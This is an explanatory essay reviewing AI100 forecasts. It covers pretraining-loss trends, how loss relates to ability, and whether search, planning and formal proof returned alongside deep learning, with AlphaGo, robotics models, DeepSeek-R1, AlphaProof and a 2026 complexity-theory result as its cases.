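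*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the company's internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining had reached its limit. It is compatible with the panel's narrower claim about constraints, because better algorithms can get more out of the same data and chips. The chart doesn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computing power, since it plots loss against the date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute instead. The exponent for computing power in the 2020 scaling laws was 0.05, so without better methods, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take very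 roughly (0.91/0.76)²⁰, or about 37 times the computing power. That exponent came from web text and may not hold for OpenAI's code.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, also argues for a less dramatic explanation of the bend: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved this and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part shows OpenAI catching up, and the rate should drop again. gw presents this as the default hypothesis, not as established fact. It fits the long flat stretch before the bend, and a longer record from several laboratories would help to test it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, has since published a curve for Anthropic's models that also falls over time.

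Part of the bend could come from the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) mentions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4 and may not have corrected for this. Suppose the old method splits a file into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.9, for a total of 900. If the new method splits it into 900 longer tokens, an equally good model will have an average loss of 1.0. Without a correction, the models after GPT-4 would look worse than they were, and progress before 2026 would look too slow. OpenAI acknowledged that the test set was also small, though the blog's author doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

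### Loss and ability

Falling loss shows that a model predicts unseen text better, and Kaplan, first author on the 2020 scaling laws paper, considers it a good guide to how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't reflect anything done after pretraining, including instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155 that December. The third panel's account of a frontier moving towards reasoning therefore fits OpenAI well in that period.

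The two measures diverged in the other direction in 2026. OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend, while Epoch AI's index and another measure of ability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR researchers' hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output. The loss doesn't measure this, because it scores one token at a time on existing text. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist had noticed that the index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. The pretraining curve shows no corresponding change.

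An average also gives every token the same weight, however much depends on it. Suppose a program of 1,000 tokens works only if one particular token is right, and a new model raises the probability of that token from 1% to 90% while predicting the rest no better. The program will now usually work instead of almost always failing, yet the average loss falls by only ln(90)/1,000, or 0.0045. A similar fall spread evenly over all the tokens might make no visible difference. This is one reason we can't predict from a loss curve which abilities will appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in the same blog, objected that nobody had predicted the losses at which the earlier ones would appear.

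## Robots, planning and proof: did older methods return?

The 2016 panel expected traditional AI to return once researchers met the limits of purely end-to-end deep learning, but it didn't say what would count as a return. One way to test the forecast is to look at what older methods do in modern systems. A system supports the forecast if an older method helps find the answer, for example by searching through possible moves, and counts against it if a neural network does everything. A system in which a network finds the answer and an older method only checks it falls in between.

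The answer also depends on which older method is meant. The appendix to AI100 lists search, planning and reasoning with stored knowledge among the traditional areas, and the panel urged young researchers to learn from control theory too. Search could return without planning and logic because it can work from just the rules of a problem, while the other two, in their original form, also need a hand-written description of the world.

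### The dispute over what deep learning lacked

A few months before the panel reported, *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compared how people and networks learn Frostbite, a video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. After about 924 hours of play, a DeepMind network scored less than 10% as much as a professional gamer who had practised for two hours. Later versions came close to the gamer's score, but one was barely better than random play after its first two hours.

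Lake and colleagues thought people learn faster because they build a causal model of the game, or an understanding of what makes what happen. People can also form new ideas by recombining familiar parts, an ability called compositionality. Someone who understands Frostbite can immediately try for the lowest possible score or touch every ice floe exactly once, whereas the network would need retraining for each new goal.

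Lake and colleagues accepted the objection that people bring years of experience to the game while the network starts from nothing, and argued that machines therefore need a similar starting point. They doubted that more data and computing power would provide it, though they thought the idea worth trying. For language, pretraining later provided much of that starting point, since GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples.

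*Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) listed ten limits, including the need for large amounts of data, weak transfer to new situations and no built-in distinction between cause and correlation. The central limit was that networks fail outside the range of their training examples. Marcus illustrated this with a 1997 experiment in which small networks were trained to copy binary numbers. Networks trained only on even numbers copied even numbers correctly, including some new ones, but output 14 when given 15.

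The gradient explains this failure. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the input for the last digit was always 0 in training. Because the gradient for a weight has that weight's input as a factor, the weights on this input never changed. The network also learned to always output 0 as the last digit, so it turned 1111 (15) into 1110 (14). Adding layers did not help, and training on more even numbers would not have helped either.

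Marcus wanted to keep deep learning for perception and combine it with symbolic systems for inference and abstraction. He considered self-supervised learning as an alternative but saw no progress there towards open-ended inference. That judgement now looks mistaken. Language models easily answer such questions as whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin, which he gave as an example of what deep learning could not handle. A few odd numbers in the training data would have fixed the 1997 network, and training on much of the internet similarly provides relevant examples for most everyday questions, but the problem remains where data are narrow.

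In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) drew the opposite conclusion from seventy years of AI research. In chess, Go, speech and vision, researchers had built in their own knowledge of the subject, which helped at first but later held back progress. General methods that could use more computing power eventually won by a large margin. Sutton named two such methods, learning and search, and search is one of the panel's traditional methods. His argument therefore counts against Marcus's symbolic knowledge, but not against a return of search. It is also most convincing where computing power can produce more experience, as in a board game, and less so for a robot that has to move real objects.

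In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), Bengio, LeCun and Hinton agreed with the critics about many of deep learning's weaknesses. They wrote that scaling would improve existing systems a lot but could not by itself overcome "fundamental deficiencies". Networks needed too many labels or trials, adapted poorly to changed conditions, and did best at tasks that people perform without effort. Like symbolic AI researchers, they wanted systems that could reason deliberately, step by step, and handle abstract variables. But they wanted neural networks to learn these abilities while still computing with lists of real numbers and learning by gradient descent.

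The second AI100 panel leaned towards Marcus's view that year. In *SQ3. What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?*, it nearly repeated the 2016 forecast, writing that robust generalisation would "likely require the integration of symbolic and probabilistic reasoning".

### AlphaGo and its successors

The first panel cited AlphaGo as an example of a system that combines several methods. Search alone can't master Go because the game has too many possible sequences of moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives figures of about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game, or roughly 250¹⁵⁰ (10³⁶⁰) sequences. AlphaGo used a policy network to suggest moves worth examining and a value network to estimate who would win from a position, so the search could stop long before the end of the game.

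DeepMind first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from games between people. The network predicted the player's move correctly 57% of the time, against 44% for the best earlier system. A copy of it then played against earlier versions of itself. A win gave a reward of +1 and a loss −1, and training made the winning side's moves more likely. After this training, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

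The value network was harder to train. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions differ by a single stone and share the same winner. The team solved this by using 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play.

During a match, AlphaGo explored a tree of possible continuations. For each move it stored the policy network's probability P, the number of times N that it had tried the move, and the average evaluation Q of the positions that followed. It then tried the move with the highest value of

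Q + cP/(1 + N),

where c controls how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried. To evaluate a new position, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played to the end by a faster, cruder policy. After many such trials, it played the move it had tried most often.

Suppose that c is 1 and the policy network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.3. Both start with Q = 0, so the search tries A first. If the evaluation is 0.1, A's score becomes 0.1 + 0.6/2 = 0.4, and the search tries A again. If the second evaluation is −0.1, A's average falls to 0 and its score to 0.6/3 = 0.2, which puts B ahead at 0.3. If B's evaluation is 0.5, its score rises to 0.5 + 0.3/2 = 0.65, and the search stays with B for now, having found a better move than the network's first choice.

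AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. A version that relied on the policy network without search was far weaker. Earlier programs that searched without deep networks had reached strong amateur level. AlphaGo therefore clearly passes the test, although it came before the forecast and so can't confirm it. The policy network trained only on human games guided the search better than a copy that was a stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggested this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

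AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and began with random play and the rules. It kept the search and also used it to train the network. After each search, training moved the network towards the move the search had chosen, so in the example above the network would learn to prefer B. The improved network then made the next search stronger. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a champion 100–0. AlphaGo Zero matches Sutton's lesson almost exactly, since it removed human knowledge and kept search and learning.

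It didn't answer the complaint about data. Lake and colleagues estimated that AlphaGo had learned from 100 million games or more, whereas its opponent Lee Sedol had probably played about 50,000 in his life. EfficientZero, from Ye, Liu and colleagues' *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), needed less data because it learned a model of each video game and searched ahead in it. After two hours of play per game, its median score across 26 games was above the human level, though its score on Frostbite was still far below.

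### Robots

Labelled photographs were fairly easy to collect, but each training example for a robot has to pair its camera images with the right movement at every moment, and the internet contains very few such recordings. Usually a person has to steer the robot through the task to make one. If each demonstration takes a minute, one robot working eight hours a day would need almost seven years to collect 1.2 million, the number of training pictures in the ImageNet contest. The recordings may also be of little use to a robot with different arms.

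A robot that learns by trial and error needs no demonstrations, but 30 million attempts at a minute each would take 57 years. The early attempts are also close to random, which is dangerous in a kitchen, unlike in a game of Go. Engineers can train robots in simulation instead, but simulations don't reproduce friction and contact exactly.

The 2016 panel wrote that traditional control in robotics had "by and large given way" to data-driven methods, but this was premature. Five years later, the second AI100 panel noted that Boston Dynamics' agile robots Atlas and Spot combined learning with classical control theory and "painstaking engineering and design". A classical controller works from a formula. For example, it may apply force to a joint in proportion to how far the joint is from its target angle. The panel also mentioned Cassie, a two-legged robot that used deep reinforcement learning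 to walk and run, so the older approach was already losing ground.

Vision-language-action models go further towards end-to-end learning. Engineers take a network pretrained on pictures and text and train it on robot recordings to produce movements. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, which tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Only about 400 hours of that data came from mobile robots doing household work, and most of the rest came from other robots and the web. The model first writes the next step in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the movements, which simple classical controllers carry out. It has no separate planning program, because the network itself learns planning, which the panel had described as a mainstay of early AI.

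Test scores for such models can be very high. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Kim, Finn and Liang reported an average success rate of 97.1% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with household objects. But Fei, Wang and colleagues found in *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) that modest changes to the tasks, such as a different camera angle or starting position for the robot, cut success rates from about 95% to below 30%. Marcus had cited a similar result from the video game Breakout, where a trained network failed when the paddle was moved to a different height. His criticism holds up well in robotics, where data are still narrow.

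### Learning to reason from checkable answers

Language models learned to reason in the way Bengio, LeCun and Hinton had hoped, without a separate symbolic component. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) gave a pretrained model mathematics problems with known answers. The model wrote several solutions to each, and a simple program compared each final answer with the correct one. For coding problems, the program ran tests.

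Suppose the model writes four solutions and one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Training subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives 1.73 for the right solution and −0.58 for each wrong one. It then makes every token of the right solution more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, these values are all zero and the model learns nothing, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard.

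An early version, R1-Zero, learned this way without any worked solutions to imitate. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, rose from about 16% to over 70%. Its solutions became longer, and it began to go back and correct its own steps, which nobody had programmed it to do. However, the method gives the full reward to a faulty argument that happens to end in the right number.

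DeepSeek's team also tried tree search like AlphaGo's but abandoned it. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of more than 100,000, while a Go player chooses from about 250 moves, and the team struggled to train a value network that could guide the search. The older method that remained was used only to check answers during training. This is fairly strong evidence against a strict reading of the forecast, because a capable team tried the traditional method and did better without it.

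### Finding a proof and checking it

A proof is harder to check than a final answer because any step can be wrong. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, requires people or models to write every step formally. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against fixed rules of logic.

For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers, 2k and 2m, is even, the proof has to supply a whole number whose double is 2k + 2m. The kernel accepts k + m and rejects k × m, but it doesn't have to find k + m, and in hard problems nearly all the difficulty is in finding what to supply. The kernel also can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended, so people still have to read the statement.

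DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to find proofs as well as to check them. It treated proving a statement as a game. A language model suggested the next step, Lean carried it out and returned what remained to be proved, and a tree search decided which attempts to continue. The model then learned from the proofs that succeeded. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored at silver-medal level, though people had translated the problems into Lean and some solutions took up to three days. AlphaProof is the clearest case for the forecast because search and formal logic, both traditional methods, helped find the proofs. They also made up for a known limit of deep learning, which is that language models tend to write convincing but wrong proofs.

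A year later, AI systems no longer needed the older methods to reach this level. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems of the 2025 Olympiad in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit and without Lean. Harmonic's Aristotle also solved five, combining a language model with proof search in Lean. The 2021 AI100 panel had described a gold medal as an open challenge, but its version required proofs that a theorem prover could check within ten minutes, so solutions in ordinary language don't qualify.

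In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis was about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. There are 2ⁿ possible assignments for n variables, and under the hypothesis, every method's running time grows exponentially with n in the worst case. The result came with a machine-checked Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), based on an algorithm that an internal Claude model found without human input.

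The models produced the new ideas, and the Lean proof established that OpenAI's result was correct. Under the test, Lean's role counts as checking, unless a model also relied on Lean's responses while working. Checking matters a great deal for a result that overturns a standard assumption, but it contributes less here than search does in AlphaGo.

### Two readings of the forecast

On one reading, the forecast came true in hybrid systems, since few of the strongest systems were purely end-to-end. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaProof both needed search, proof checkers became more important as models began to produce new mathematics, and classical controllers still move the joints of robots run by neural networks.

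On the other reading, learning took over tasks that older methods had done and kept the older tools as aids. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, is a good example. They used Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that searches ahead, to evaluate moves from 10 million games, and trained a transformer to predict the evaluations. The transformer then played online blitz chess at grandmaster level without searching. Lake and colleagues had already written in 2016 that a system that plans could generate training data for a faster one that doesn't.

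The first reading fits board games and formal proof, where exact rules make search reliable, while the second fits language and reasoning better. Neither gives much support to the idea that hand-written knowledge about the world returned. The panel was right that older methods would remain useful, but less accurate about why. Researchers often kept search and proof checkers because these tools added performance or certainty, even where end-to-end learning had not reached a limit.
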